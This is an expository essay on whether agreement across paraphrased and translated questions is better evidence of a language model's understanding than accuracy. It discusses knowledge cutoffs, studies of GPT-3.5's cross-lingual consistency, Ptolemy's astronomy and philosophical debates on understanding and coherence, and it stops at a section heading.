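# Consistency Across Rephrasings as a Test of Understanding in Language Models

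## The argument and what it means for a model to be consistent

A large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Researchers usually test what a model has learned by asking it a list of questions and comparing each answer with a reference answer. The share that match is the model's *accuracy*. A less common method is to ask one question in several wordings or languages and compare the answers with one another. The share of comparisons in which the answers agree, whether or not they are correct, is the model's *consistency*.

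Consistency matters in practice because two people who ask the same question in different words should get the same answer. Some researchers also argue that agreement between a model's answers is better evidence of understanding than a high score against current facts. Their standard example is a model whose information is out of date.

### Where a model's facts come from

A language model learns facts by learning to predict text. Developers collect a very large body of writing and have the model assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). They then adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the token that came next in the text becomes a little more probable. To continue "The capital of France is" well, the model has to favour "Paris". Nobody enters this fact, and the model contains no table of capitals. Later training on sample conversations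 gets the model to answer questions instead of continuing them.

Data collection has to stop before training finishes, and a released model's weights ordinarily stay fixed. The model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which its training data contain nothing. This date is imprecise in practice. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that developers publish it to tell users when answers become unreliable, and that the real cutoff can fall a few months after the stated one. An *outdated answer* is one that was correct at the cutoff and is wrong now. Many assistants can avoid giving one by searching the web, but the argument concerns the information stored in the weights.

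This training does not directly reward a model for being consistent. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Wikipedia and Reddit, which differ in style and may contradict each other on a fact. A model can predict both well by using the style as a cue, giving one answer after an encyclopaedic sentence and a different one after a chatty sentence. Any consistency a model does show therefore needs an explanation.

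### The argument in premises

Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, imagine a model that has seen only economic data from 2020 and has to answer questions about 2023. It may give the same old answers however the questioner phrases the question. The answers are wrong, but Kunievsky and Evans take their agreement as a sign that the model has formed "a coherent and unified world model". Spelled out, the reasoning runs:

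1. A model learns facts from its training data. When the world changes after the cutoff, an outdated answer reflects the age of the data and is no sign that the model made poor use of them.
2. A system with a *unified internal model* of a matter, meaning one stored representation that it draws on in every context, gives the same answer however someone asks about that matter.
3. A system with separate habits for separate wordings has no such reason to give the same answer, and will often give different ones.
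4. Agreement between answers is therefore evidence that the system has a unified internal model.
5. A match with present facts is weaker evidence of this, because it depends on when the developers stopped collecting text, and because a habit tied to one wording can produce it.
6. So, for judging whether a model understands a matter, consistency counts for more than accuracy against present facts.

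The conclusion also needs an unstated premise, that understanding a matter consists at least partly in having a unified internal model of it. Most people in this debate grant that. The argument depends mainly on the contrast between one representation and many separate habits. Agreement across phrasings supports the unified model only to the extent that it is more likely under that hypothesis than under separate habits. Suppose a unified model would agree with itself 95% of the time and a bundle of habits 30% of the time. Agreement then multiplies the odds on the unified model by about three. But if the old training text gave the same name in every phrasing, each habit would have learned that name, and the bundle might agree 90% of the time. The odds would then hardly change. Agreement is therefore the strongest evidence of a unified model when it concerns facts that the training text did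 not repeat in every form.

The premise about old data also needs a qualification. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked two small open models, whose training data ended in 2023, about 18 facts that change regularly, such as the host city of the latest Summer Olympics. Before any conversation training, the models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff for 4% of prompts. For 81% they gave a real answer that was already out of date at the cutoff, and for the remaining 15% they invented one. Older answers have probably had more time to accumulate mentions, which may explain why the models favored them.

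*The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case. Llama 2, with a cutoff of September 2022, named Thomas Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026. Tuchel had left the club in December 2020. Before attributing a wrong answer to the cutoff, one has to check who held the post on the cutoff date.

### One question in five wordings

Two imaginary models are each asked, in five wordings, who the mayor of a certain town is. The town recently got a new mayor. Model A names the former mayor every time. Model B names the current mayor three times and two different wrong people the other two times. Elazar and colleagues score consistency by counting pairs of answers. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs among *n* answers, so five answers make ten pairs.

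| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Former mayor, five times | Current mayor three times, two different wrong names |
| Accuracy | 0 of 5 (0%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Consistency | 10 of 10 pairs (100%) | 3 of 10 pairs (30%) |

Model A's answers suggest that all five wordings lead to one stored fact, which was true when its training data ended. The name belongs to a real former mayor, and Elbadry and colleagues distinguish recalling a past office-holder from producing a name that appears nowhere in the record, although both count as errors in an ordinary accuracy score. But Model A could instead have five separate habits, all learned from the same old newspapers. It might even have a default name that it gives for any town's mayor. Elazar and colleagues included a baseline that always gives the most common answer for a type of question, whatever the subject, and it was 100% consistent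 but only 23% accurate. Asking Model A about the mayor of another town would expose such a default.

Unless it guessed correctly, Model B has evidently learned the newer fact, but it seems able to retrieve it only from some wordings. Knowledge that a model can use in one wording or language but not in another is called *form-dependent knowledge*. Elazar and colleagues found many cases of it in BERT, a long-superseded fill-in-the-blank model, which gave a man's birthplace as Amsterdam, Madagascar or Luxembourg depending on the sentence. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) treats such cases separately from errors due to missing or outdated knowledge, because the model may have the fact and still fail to produce it consistently.

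Model B may instead be unsure, giving the current mayor a probability of 60% and each of two rivals 20% under every wording. Five answers drawn from that distribution would yield, on average, 4.4 agreeing pairs out of ten, close to what we see. A person who half remembers an election might answer just as inconsistently. For this reason, Kunievsky and Evans compare whole distributions of answers. Under their definition, a model must give the same distribution of answers to any two prompts with the same intent, and different distributions when the intents differ. Applying this definition to Model B would require asking it the question many times in each wording.

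Someone who only wants to know who the mayor is should of course ask Model B, and take the majority answer.

### Weaker and stronger tests

"Consistent" can mean several things. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, surveyed the research and found no agreed definition. Some studies draw several answers to an identical prompt and others vary the prompt. It helps to put the tests in order, from the least demanding to the most:

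1. **The same prompt, repeated.** Does the model name the same mayor each time?
2. **A paraphrase.** "Who is the mayor?" becomes "Name the person who runs the town hall."
3. **A translation.** The question comes in Finnish.
4. **A linked question.** This is a different question whose answer depends on the same fact, such as which party the mayor belongs to.
5. **A new task that uses the fact.** Asked to draft an invitation to the mayor, does the model address it to the same person?

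Each step removes a cue that a shallow habit could rely on. A repeated prompt keeps every word the same. A paraphrase usually keeps the proper names and some of the vocabulary, while a translation changes nearly all the words but keeps the same request. A linked question changes the request too, so a memorised pairing of "mayor" with a name is no longer enough. In a new task, the prompt also no longer indicates that the fact is relevant.

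A model that passes an easier test may therefore still fail a harder one. A model that always picks its most probable next token will normally give exactly the same answer to a repeated prompt. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models this way on factual and mathematical questions, then paraphrased the questions. In the worst case, 47% of the sets of paraphrases produced conflicting results, although average accuracy typically changed by no more than five percentage points. For the factual questions they compared grades (correct, incorrect, not attempted), so two different wrong names counted as agreement and the true rate of conflict may be higher. The models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, are no longer the best available, but the gap between the two tests does not depend on using the best models.

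In *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, Wolfram and Schein found that GPT-4o repeated its mistakes when a prompt was rephrased or translated, but often did not when given a substantially different prompt that relied on the same information.

Experiments by van Adrichem and colleagues show that a model can state a fact correctly but fail to use it. They gave a small model a standing instruction that specified the current year, and tested 351 different years. When asked for the year, the model gave the right one 94.6% of the time. They also had it continue phrases such as "In 2010 there", where the choice between "was" and "will" depends on the current year. The tense matched the instructed year in only 1.7% of cases. For example, with the year set to 1988, the model answered 1988 when asked but still used the past tense for 2010.

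Success on the harder tests is more impressive, but failure is more difficult to interpret. A model may fail in Finnish because its Finnish is poor, or fail to name the mayor's party because it never learned which party the mayor belongs to.

### Necessary, sufficient, or better than accuracy

People who recommend consistency as a test of understanding may be making any of three claims, which need different support.

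*Consistency is necessary for understanding.* On this view, a model that contradicts itself when a question is rephrased does not fully understand the matter. Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2021) say in *Accurate, yet inconsistent?* that models should behave consistently if they truly understand language. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024) looked for necessary criteria for grasping meaning in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, where they put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in paraphrase and translation. In the essay *LLMs Don't Have a Coherent Model of the World*, David Manheim similarly argues that people are often wrong about the world but usually in coherent ways, and that an ideal reasoner would answer every question from one consistent model. When a reader asked whether language models therefore have no model of the world, the reply was that they have many fragmentary ones.

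Manheim also gives a reason not to take the necessity claim too strictly. A single model for everything would be useless, and a biologist thinking about hormones sensibly ignores the underlying physics. Coherence requires knowing which model to use when. A system that understands may therefore reason differently in different settings, but its answers to a plain question, such as who is mayor, should still agree. People aren't perfectly consistent either. When Jang and colleagues swapped the order of two labelled sentences and asked again how they were related, their human annotators gave the same answer between 92% and 98% of the time, depending on the task.

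*Consistency is sufficient for understanding.* Hardly anyone holds this about agreement alone, and the counterexamples are easy to find. One small model that Jang and colleagues trained to judge whether two sentences were equivalent answered "equivalent" to every pair. It was 100% consistent, and they concluded that it understood nothing. Kunievsky and Evans come closest to a sufficiency claim, but their definition adds the requirement that answers change when the intent changes, which rules out that model and the commonest-answer baseline. A model that meets both requirements has, by their definition, a world model, true or false. ("Sufficient" in their title means something else: good enough that a given evaluator, judging the content of answers, cannot tell the difference.)

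Ohmer and colleagues disagree about what passing the test would prove. They point out that even a perfectly consistent model could have learned each form separately, with no shared meaning behind them, so the test mainly provides evidence that a model lacks understanding. The two positions differ over what a world model is. If the term describes behaviour, any model that behaves in the required way has one. But "unified internal model" describes a mechanism here, so behaviour is only a clue, and Ohmer and colleagues are right to be cautious.

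*Consistency is better evidence than accuracy.* This claim could be true even if the other two were false, and it is the one the argument from outdated data depends on. Kunievsky and Evans assert it. Some figures from Jang and colleagues fit it well. On a task of judging whether one sentence implies another, the model RoBERTa-large was right 90% of the time and the human annotators 77%. After the order of the sentences changed, the people kept their answers in 96% of cases and the model kept its answers in 64%. Few would conclude from the accuracy scores that the model understood English sentences better than the people did.

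Elazar and colleagues treated consistency as separate from accuracy, without ranking the two. They stated that consistency does not require correct answers and measured each on its own, but found that the two tend to rise together. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, found the same in newer models, where answers were more often correct if they stayed the same when an irrelevant sentence was added before the question. Yet in their comparison, repeating the prompt unchanged predicted correctness slightly better than paraphrasing it on all six benchmarks. A more demanding test of understanding is therefore not necessarily a better guide to whether an answer is true. Stability would probably also mislead for facts that have changed since the cutoff, as with Model A, whose answer about the mayor is completely consistent but wrong.

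A model's accuracy depends on the date of the facts used to score it. Model A gets 100% when scored against a list of mayors from its own cutoff date. Old training data lowers a model's score when the answer sheet is more recent, but an examiner can correct this by using answers from the right date. The same method would be a fair way to score a historical model, one trained only on text written before a chosen year. Even with the right answer sheet, however, a model can score well on one phrasing of every question and still give different answers when the questions are rephrased.

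## Ptolemy's astronomy and understanding through a false theory

People held consistent but mistaken pictures of the world long before language models did. One was the astronomy of Claudius Ptolemy, who worked in Alexandria in the second century AD and placed a motionless Earth at the centre of the universe. Astronomers writing in Greek, Arabic and Latin relied on his system for about 1,400 years and predicted the planets' positions well with it. Their case helps to show whether someone can understand something through a false theory.

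### How the system predicted planetary positions

Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars, but about every 26 months it stops, moves backwards for some ten weeks and then goes forward again. Ptolemy reproduced this with two circles. The planet moves around a small circle, the *epicycle*, while the centre of the epicycle moves around a large circle, the *deferent*. On the side of the epicycle nearest the Earth, the two motions oppose each other.

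For Mars, Ptolemy gave the deferent a radius of 60 units and the epicycle a radius of 39.5. The epicycle's centre advances by 0.524 degrees a day, and the line from that centre to the planet turns by 0.986 degrees a day. With the Earth at the centre of the deferent, Mars at its nearest is 60 − 39.5 = 20.5 units away, and its apparent motion there is

(60 × 0.524 − 39.5 × 0.986) / 20.5 ≈ −0.37 degrees a day.

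The minus sign means that Mars is moving backwards, at about the rate that observers see. Ptolemy improved the fit by shifting the Earth slightly away from the deferent's centre and having the epicycle's centre move at a steady rate as seen from the *equant*, a point on the opposite side of the deferent's centre. To find Mars on a given date, an astronomer counted the days from a fixed starting date, multiplied them by the two daily rates, dropped the complete turns and corrected the remaining angles using tables. Predicted planetary positions were usually right to within a degree or two, though the error for Mars could be larger.

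An astronomer who had mastered all this could work out where a planet would be next spring or had been a century earlier, when it would turn back, and when to expect an eclipse. The answers agreed however a client phrased the question, because the astronomer calculated them all from the same circles.

Ptolemy's picture of the heavens was false. Mars has no epicycle, and it appears to go backwards when the Earth, on a smaller and faster orbit, overtakes it. Some of Ptolemy's errors showed only on questions he had not built his models to answer. His model of the Moon gave good positions, but it made the Moon's greatest distance about twice its least, so the Moon should sometimes look almost twice as wide as at other times, and it plainly does not. In his arrangement Venus could never look nearly full, but in 1610 Galileo saw through a telescope that it sometimes does. A test with only questions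 about positions would have missed both errors.

The predictions succeeded because the epicycle reproduced the effect of the Earth's orbit. Ptolemy's ratio of 39.5 to 60 is 0.66, and the Earth's distance from the Sun is 0.66 of Mars's. For Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, he also kept the line from the epicycle's centre to the planet parallel to the line from the Earth to the Sun, but he did not explain why the motions of three planets should be tied to the Sun's. The system was also not perfectly unified, since his main work, the *Almagest*, treats each planet separately and has no common scale of distances.

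### Whether understanding requires truth

Nearly all philosophers agree that knowledge requires truth. Nobody ever knew that the Sun goes round the Earth, however good their reasons for believing it. It is less clear whether understanding requires truth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* distinguishes understanding why something happened from understanding a whole subject. Most authors require truth for understanding why. For example, a person who blames an arsonist for a fire caused by faulty wiring does not understand why the house burned down. By the same standard, Ptolemy's followers did not understand why Mars sometimes appears to move backward across the sky. It is more open to dispute whether they understood planetary motion as a subject.

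Jonathan Kvanvig thinks that a person understands a subject only if their central beliefs about it are true, though minor errors do little harm. Otherwise, a coherent delusion brought on by drugs could count as understanding the events it concerned. The requirement also fits how people talk, since a student who gets a bad grade says "I thought I understood this" rather than "I understood this". Beyond truth, Kvanvig looks only at how the person connects the beliefs. *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* (Grimm, 2006) discusses Kvanvig's example of a reader who happens to pick the one accurate history of the Comanches from among many bad ones. Kvanvig says that this reader has understanding but is too lucky to have knowledge.

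The belief that the Earth does not move is about as central to Ptolemy's astronomy as a belief can be, so on Kvanvig's view Ptolemy's followers did not understand the planets. Critics usually reply that Kvanvig needs to explain what makes a belief central. His view also implies that one false central belief would prevent a person from understanding a large subject, even if everything else they believed about it were true.

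Linda Zagzebski gives more weight to what a thinker can check by introspection. In *Recovering Understanding* (2001), she describes understanding as a grasp of structures, such as a car, a piece of music or a network of causes. She holds that nobody can understand something without being aware of understanding it. A thinker cannot check truth in this way, and she accepts that some understanding does not require it. Her example is the rule that objects fall to Earth with an acceleration of 32 feet per second per second. The rule is false because it ignores the pull of everything except the Earth, but the full truth would be too complicated to be much use to us.

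Grimm replies with the example of a broken refrigerator. You find the cord unplugged and think you understand why the refrigerator stopped. In fact it had short-circuited, and someone unplugged it afterwards for fear of fire. Your explanation seems to fit, but it is wrong. You do have the general idea that refrigerators need electricity, but that too is a claim about the world and could have been false. I find it hard to see how Zagzebski's test could separate this case from real understanding, since the two feel the same.

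In *Understanding and The Facts* (2007), Catherine Elgin points out that Copernicus had the Earth travel around the Sun in a circle, which is false, and that Kepler replaced the circle with an ellipse. Astronomers now describe how the Earth and the Sun move relative to each other. Each step improved our understanding of the planets, and nobody claims that the last one is the final truth. Elgin also cites the ideal gas law, which treats gas molecules as having no size and no attraction for one another. No such gas exists, but physicists show no sign of giving up the law.

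One answer is to put "approximately" in front of the law, as Tamer Nawar suggests in *Veritism refuted?* (2019). Elgin objects in *Replies* (2020) that the amended sentence cannot always replace the law in a calculation. The amendment would not help Ptolemy anyway because, as Ross notes in *The Truth About Better Understanding?* (2021), it is not even approximately true that the Sun revolves around a static Earth.

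Ross nevertheless thinks that understanding consists only of true beliefs. A false theory can bring many true beliefs with it. Unlike people who explained the sky by myths, the first astronomers to adopt an Earth-centred model learned that many heavenly bodies have regular orbits and do not move at the will of a god. (The point about gods is historically doubtful, since Ptolemy called the heavenly bodies divine.) Ross also gives the example of children who believe that humans descended from apes, which is not strictly true. A child who thinks the change was gradual understands evolution better than one who thinks it happened overnight, although both hold the same false belief. And if two children already share all the relevant true beliefs, teaching one of them the false belief adds nothing to that child's understanding.

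This accounts well for what Ptolemy's followers got right, such as the fact that Mars goes backwards only around the time when it stands opposite the Sun. It accounts less well for how they connected so many such facts. They derived them from the epicycles, without which they would have had little more than a long list of dates. Elgin makes a similar point about modern models. Scientists often have no other way to study the phenomena, so once they discard the model, they have no reason to believe the truths they extracted from it.

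### Understanding a theory and understanding the planets

A modern historian may know Ptolemy's theory thoroughly without believing it. In *Elgin on understanding*, Elgin discusses a similar case from Gordon (2019), in which Stella, a creationist, teaches the theory of evolution competently but does not accept it. Elgin says that Stella understands the theory, much as a literary scholar understands *Paradise Lost*, but does not understand how the diversity of life came about.

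The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes a related distinction, due to John Greco, between what someone understands and the representation through which they understand it. A driver with a stuck fuel gauge may read it perfectly and still be wrong about how much fuel is in the tank. Similarly, Ptolemy's followers understood his circles very well but were wrong about the planets the circles were meant to represent.

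Elgin's defence of false theories does not automatically cover these astronomers. She distinguishes believing a statement from accepting it, which means being willing to reason with it for some purpose. A physicist accepts the ideal gas law knowing that it is an idealisation, but most of Ptolemy's followers believed that the Earth stood still. They fare better under her general standard, which lets people accept a set of commitments only when they have no more reasonable one to choose instead. Ptolemy's astronomy could meet that standard in the second century but not now.

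### Whether coherence is evidence of truth

Even if a false picture can provide understanding, we can still ask whether a picture's coherence is a reason to think it true. In 1985 Laurence BonJour defended a strong form of *coherentism*, the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* lists his criteria for coherence, which go beyond freedom from contradiction and include many inferential connections between beliefs and few unexplained anomalies. The last criterion counts against Ptolemy's theory, which gives no reason why the motions of three planets are synchronized with the Sun's.

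Critics raise the *isolation objection*, that a coherent system may be cut off from the world, as the plot of a good novel is. Several coherent systems may also contradict one another. In the 1580s, for example, Tycho Brahe proposed that the Sun circles a motionless Earth while the other planets circle the Sun. His arrangement can give the same apparent planetary positions as that of Copernicus, but the two cannot both be right about what moves. BonJour answered by giving a special role to beliefs that arise spontaneously, as they do in observation. Ptolemy's system had to fit observations, so it was not isolated, but the observations available to him were compatible with more than one arrangement.

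BonJour also compared coherent beliefs to independent witnesses who tell the same story. He thought that enough agreement would establish the story even if no witness had any credibility alone. Erik Olsson proved in 2002 that this is false on the standard definition of independence. Each report multiplies the odds on the story by a factor, which is how much more likely the report is if the story is true than if it is false. A witness with no credibility has a factor of 1, so any number of such witnesses leaves the odds unchanged. Five witnesses with a factor of 2 each multiply the odds by 32. A language model that answers five paraphrases is more like one witness questioned five times, so its agreement with itself cannot count as five independent reports.

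Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that a more coherent set of claims can be less likely to be true. Suppose that a collection has 1,000 animals, of which 500 are birds. Twenty of the birds cannot fly, and ten of those are penguins. None of the other 500 animals can fly either. One person tells you that an animal called Tweety is a bird, and another tells you that Tweety cannot fly. These claims fit together badly until a third person adds that Tweety is a penguin. The third claim makes the set more coherent but less likely to be true, because 20 of the animals fit the first two claims and only 10 fit all three.

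Tomoji Shogenji's measure of coherence divides the probability that all the claims are true by the product of their separate probabilities. For the first two claims this is 0.02 / (0.5 × 0.52), or about 0.08. For all three it is 0.01 / (0.5 × 0.52 × 0.01), or about 3.8. The set of three claims is far more coherent, but only ten animals fit it, while twenty fit the set of two.

| | Bird, cannot fly | Bird, cannot fly, penguin |
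|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.08 | 3.8 |
| Probability that all claims are true, ignoring the reports | 2% | 1% |
| The same, given weak reports (factor 1.5) | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| The same, given strong reports (factor 10) | 17% | 48% |

The lower half of the table reflects an objection by Luc Bovens and Olsson. Klein and Warfield ignored that somebody had reported each claim, which is itself evidence. The larger set becomes more probable than the smaller one when the witnesses are good and independent, because the third report supports the first two, but it remains less probable when the witnesses are poor.

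Bovens and Stephan Hartmann obtained a more general result in 2003. They found two sets of three claims, the first of which is more likely to be true than the second when the witnesses are unreliable, but less likely when they are reliable. So whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, that set is less probable at some level of reliability. Olsson proved a similar theorem in 2005. Greater coherence does not guarantee a higher probability of truth, even when the witnesses are independent and individually credible and other things are equal. It may still be a useful sign of truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, computer simulations by Staffan Angere suggest that on most measures the more coherent of two sets is usually also the more probable.

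### What this allows for an outdated model

A language model with an old cutoff has an advantage over Ptolemy because some of its outdated beliefs were once true. The former mayor did hold office, but the Sun never went round the Earth. Elgin observes that replacing a statement's tense with a date can make it permanently true or false. "Smith is mayor on 1 May 2024", for example, does not go out of date when Smith leaves office. Even Ross could therefore credit Model A with some understanding of the town as it was at the cutoff, if the model has enough true beliefs about that time. Adding a date to Ptolemy's claim that the Earth is motionless would not make it true.

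For Kvanvig, the verdict depends on the subject, because the mayor's name is a minor detail in how the town's government works but central to who governs it today. Elgin's standard would allow the model to reason from an outdated picture only until something better is available, such as a newer document that someone supplies. Zagzebski's view looks the most generous because it has the weakest truth requirement, but it also requires conscious awareness of one's own understanding, and consistent answers do not show that a model has this awareness.

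Kunievsky and Evans's argument requires less than any of these. The coherent world model they describe is close to what Grimm calls *subjective understanding*, a grasp of how claims fit together, whether or not they are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that such a state counts as understanding at all. Gupta and Pruthi (2025) argue in *Beyond World Models* that even an internal model that tracks and predicts the world can fall short of human understanding.

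Consistent answers can support the claim that an outdated model has a coherent picture, but they don't establish whether it has any knowledge of the present. Arguing that an answer is probably correct because the model always gives it would require separate evidence that the model's sources were reliable and recent enough.

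## GPT-3.5 asked the same questions in paraphrase and translation

*Separating form and meaning* (Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes, 2023) proposed judging a model's understanding by whether its answers are consistent instead of whether they are correct, and tried this on GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT. A longer 2024 paper by Ohmer and colleagues added more languages and more kinds of question. Newer models replaced GPT-3.5 long ago, so its scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the reasoning behind the test applies to any model.

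### Two names for Venus

The idea goes back to the German philosopher Gottlob Frege, who asked in 1892 why a statement of the form "a = b" can be informative when "a = a" never is, even if a and b are the same thing. For example, "the morning star is the morning star" is trivial, but people had to discover that the morning star is the evening star, and that both names refer to the planet Venus. Frege concluded that an expression has both a *reference*, the thing it picks out, and a *sense*, the way it presents that thing.

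Someone who knows that both names belong to one planet will give the same answers about the morning star as about the evening star. Ohmer and colleagues extend this to whole questions. A question and its translation present the same content in different ways, so a model that has grasped the content should answer both alike. We would expect the same of a colleague fluent in French and English. (They admit that they use "sense" loosely, since for Frege two different expressions can also share a sense.)

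Frege's example also helps explain why the model writes its own paraphrases and translations, which is an unusual feature of the test. A person who has never learned that the evening star is the morning star may say different things about the two without being confused about either. Similarly, if an examiner supplied the second version of a question, the model might take it to mean something else. This is less likely when the model itself wrote the second version as an equivalent of the first. The method also saves the expense of building test sets in other languages. And since the model writes new versions for every evaluation, they cannot already be in its training data.

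### The procedure

The test has four steps:

1. Put each question *x*ᵢ to the model and record its answer *r*ᵢ.
2. Have the model paraphrase or translate each question, which gives *x*ᵢ*.
3. Put the new versions to the model and record the answers *r*ᵢ*.
4. Calculate the share of questions on which the two answers agree.

For *n* questions, the last step is

C = (1/*n*) Σ *f*(*r*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ*),

where *f* is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they do not. A model that names Marrakesh as the capital of Morocco in English, and "Marrakesch" in German, therefore counts as consistent, although the capital is Rabat.

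To compare answers across languages, Ohmer and colleagues drew up lists of equivalent names, so that "Berlin" and the Dutch "Berlijn" would count as the same city. If neither answer was on a list, they counted the two as the same only when the text was identical, ignoring capitals, punctuation and surrounding spaces. So a few of the disagreements they counted are only differences in spelling, such as "Dublin" and "Dublino".

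### What GPT-3.5 answered

The 2024 study used English, German, Italian, Dutch and Swedish. One group of questions covered simple facts: sums written out in words, the atomic numbers of chemical elements, Olympic medallists in the 100 metres and in downhill skiing, the birth years of 930 writers and the head offices of 500 companies. The rest came from four published benchmarks of language understanding. The task in PAWS is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. In XNLI, it is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. COPA involves choosing the more plausible of two causes or effects, and Belebele has multiple-choice questions about a short passage.

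GPT-3.5 chooses its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. Ohmer and colleagues kept the randomness low and ran every English question twice as a baseline. The table shows accuracy in English and consistency between the English questions and each of the other versions, in per cent.

| Questions | Accuracy in English | Same prompt twice | English paraphrase | German | Swedish |
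|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downhill medallists | 37.6 | 88.9 | 61.5 | 76.9 | 59.8 |
| 100-metre medallists | 55.4 | 90.5 | 82.4 | 80.4 | 83.8 |
| Elements, from their position in the periodic table | 37.8 | 91.1 | 77.8 | 71.1 | 70.0 |
| Writers' birth years | 76.2 | 87.1 | 82.7 | 81.2 | 77.3 |
| Company head offices | 78.2 | 97.4 | 91.2 | 89.4 | 84.8 |
| PAWS | 75.6 | 95.2 | 76.5 | 74.7 | 67.9 |
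| XNLI | 43.7 | 96.0 | 56.3 | 51.2 | 82.8 |
| COPA | 84.4 | 96.8 | 85.2 | 88.8 | 86.0 |
| Belebele | 85.9 | 97.1 | – | 84.7 | 83.3 |

Belebele has no paraphrase score because GPT-3.5 kept failing at the paraphrasing. Sometimes it ignored the passage, and sometimes it answered the question instead of rewording it.

The gap between the baseline and a paraphrase of a simple fact was largest for the downhill questions. GPT-3.5 gave the same answer to 104 of the 117 questions when the wording stayed the same, but to only 72 after a small paraphrase, from "Who won" to "Please provide the name of the athlete who won". Most of the conflicting answers were real skiers, usually people who had won a different medal in the same race or had won another competition. Averaged over the five sets of facts in the table, GPT-3.5 kept 80% of its answers when the questions were translated into German and 79%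 when they were paraphrased in English, so translation was not clearly harder than paraphrase.

### How accuracy limits consistency

The table omits the sums because their consistency scores add almost nothing to the accuracy scores. GPT-3.5 got 99.4% of the sums right in English, but only 45.2% in German and 19.2% in Swedish. Since nearly all the English answers were right, an answer in another language that matched the English one was almost always right too. Consistency with English was therefore nearly the same as accuracy in the other language. For German, consistency was 45.0% and accuracy was 45.2%.

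Accuracy also limits consistency in less extreme cases. Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions correctly in one version and 60% in the other. It must then be right in one version and wrong in the other on at least 20% of them, so its answers can agree on at most 80%. In general, the maximum consistency is 1 − |*a* − *b*| for accuracies *a* and *b*. Consistency in this example also cannot fall below 40%, because the model must answer at least 80 + 60 − 100 = 40% of the questions correctly in both versions, and correct answers agree.

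GPT-3.5 answered 37.6% of the downhill questions and 31.6% of their paraphrases correctly. With those accuracies, agreement could have been as high as 94%, but it was only 61.5%, so the difference in accuracy explains little of the disagreement.

High consistency can also go with poor accuracy. On XNLI, GPT-3.5 was right 43.7% of the time in English and 47.0% in Swedish, yet its answers in the two languages agreed 82.8% of the time. Since it can have answered at most 43.7% of the questions correctly in both languages, it must have chosen the same wrong label twice on at least 39%. A general preference for one of XNLI's three labels would produce many such matches, even if the model had no firm misunderstanding of each pair of sentences. In 2023, Ohmer and colleagues found such a preference in an earlier version of GPT-3.5, which said that the second sentence followed from the first in 48%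 of the English pairs, when the true share was a third.

### Other explanations for the disagreements

A bad translation could change a question's meaning and therefore its answer. Native speakers who checked the translated instructions found them mostly accurate, if sometimes clumsy. On the benchmarks, standard translation quality scores were high and hardly correlated with consistency (at most 0.09 in the 2023 paper and 0.21 in the 2024 one). Replacing the model's own translations with published ones lowered consistency in six of seven comparisons, by up to 5.2 percentage points. This supports the decision to let the model write its own versions.

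For the 2023 paper, Ohmer and colleagues also manually checked 993 of the cases where GPT-3.5's English and German answers disagreed. They looked for an ambiguous sentence, a faulty translation or anything else that might justify the different answers. They found no such reason in 78% of the PAWS cases and 86% of the XNLI cases.

One of the paraphrases looks faulty. When GPT-3.5 reworded the XNLI instruction, it changed "entails" to "supports", which is a weaker relation. Dark clouds support the conclusion that it will rain but do not entail it. This seems to have mattered, because agreement was 64.0% when Ohmer and colleagues changed only the instruction and 86.7% when they changed only the sentences. Much of the inconsistency on XNLI therefore seems to come from how GPT-3.5 interpreted the task, and less from how it interpreted the sentences. On Belebele, which has a simple instruction,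 translating the passage and question lowered agreement more than translating the instruction did.

The possibility that GPT-3.5 was simply unsure is harder to rule out. Ohmer and colleagues argue that it was not, because it usually repeated its answer when the prompt stayed the same. But they ran it at a temperature of 0.2. Temperature controls randomness, and a setting of 0.2 in effect raises each probability to the fifth power and rescales the results. Suppose the model gives three skiers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. These become about 92%, 7% and 1%, and two runs agree 85% of the time instead of 38%. (These figures are approximate because names usually take several tokens.) A model that is half sure of an answer can thus look almost certain, and a paraphrase that moves the second skier slightly ahead of the first will change its answer. The baseline of repeated prompts shows that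 random sampling did not cause most of the disagreements, but it does not show that the model held two different beliefs.

### Knowledge that depended on the language

Ohmer and colleagues' writers and companies came in equal numbers from five language areas, which allowed a more direct test. If GPT-3.5 stored facts independently of language, it should have had no special advantage with Dutch writers when asked in Dutch. It did a little better when the language matched the subject. Its accuracy on Dutch writers, for example, was almost four points higher in Dutch than its average across all the languages. Italian writers were the only exception, and the overall effect was statistically significant (p = 0.001). This is form-dependent knowledge, but an advantage of a few points cannot account for most of the disagreements in the table.

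In a more vivid example from the 2023 paper, one sentence listed famous jazz clubs, including one in Culver City, and another said that Los Angeles has no famous jazz clubs. GPT-3.5 correctly classified the pair as a contradiction in English, but in German it classified the second sentence as following from the first. Ohmer and colleagues suggest that English text more often mentions that Culver City is part of Los Angeles. The example is weaker than they make it sound, since the first sentence also named a club in Hollywood.

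### Why a shared error is stronger evidence

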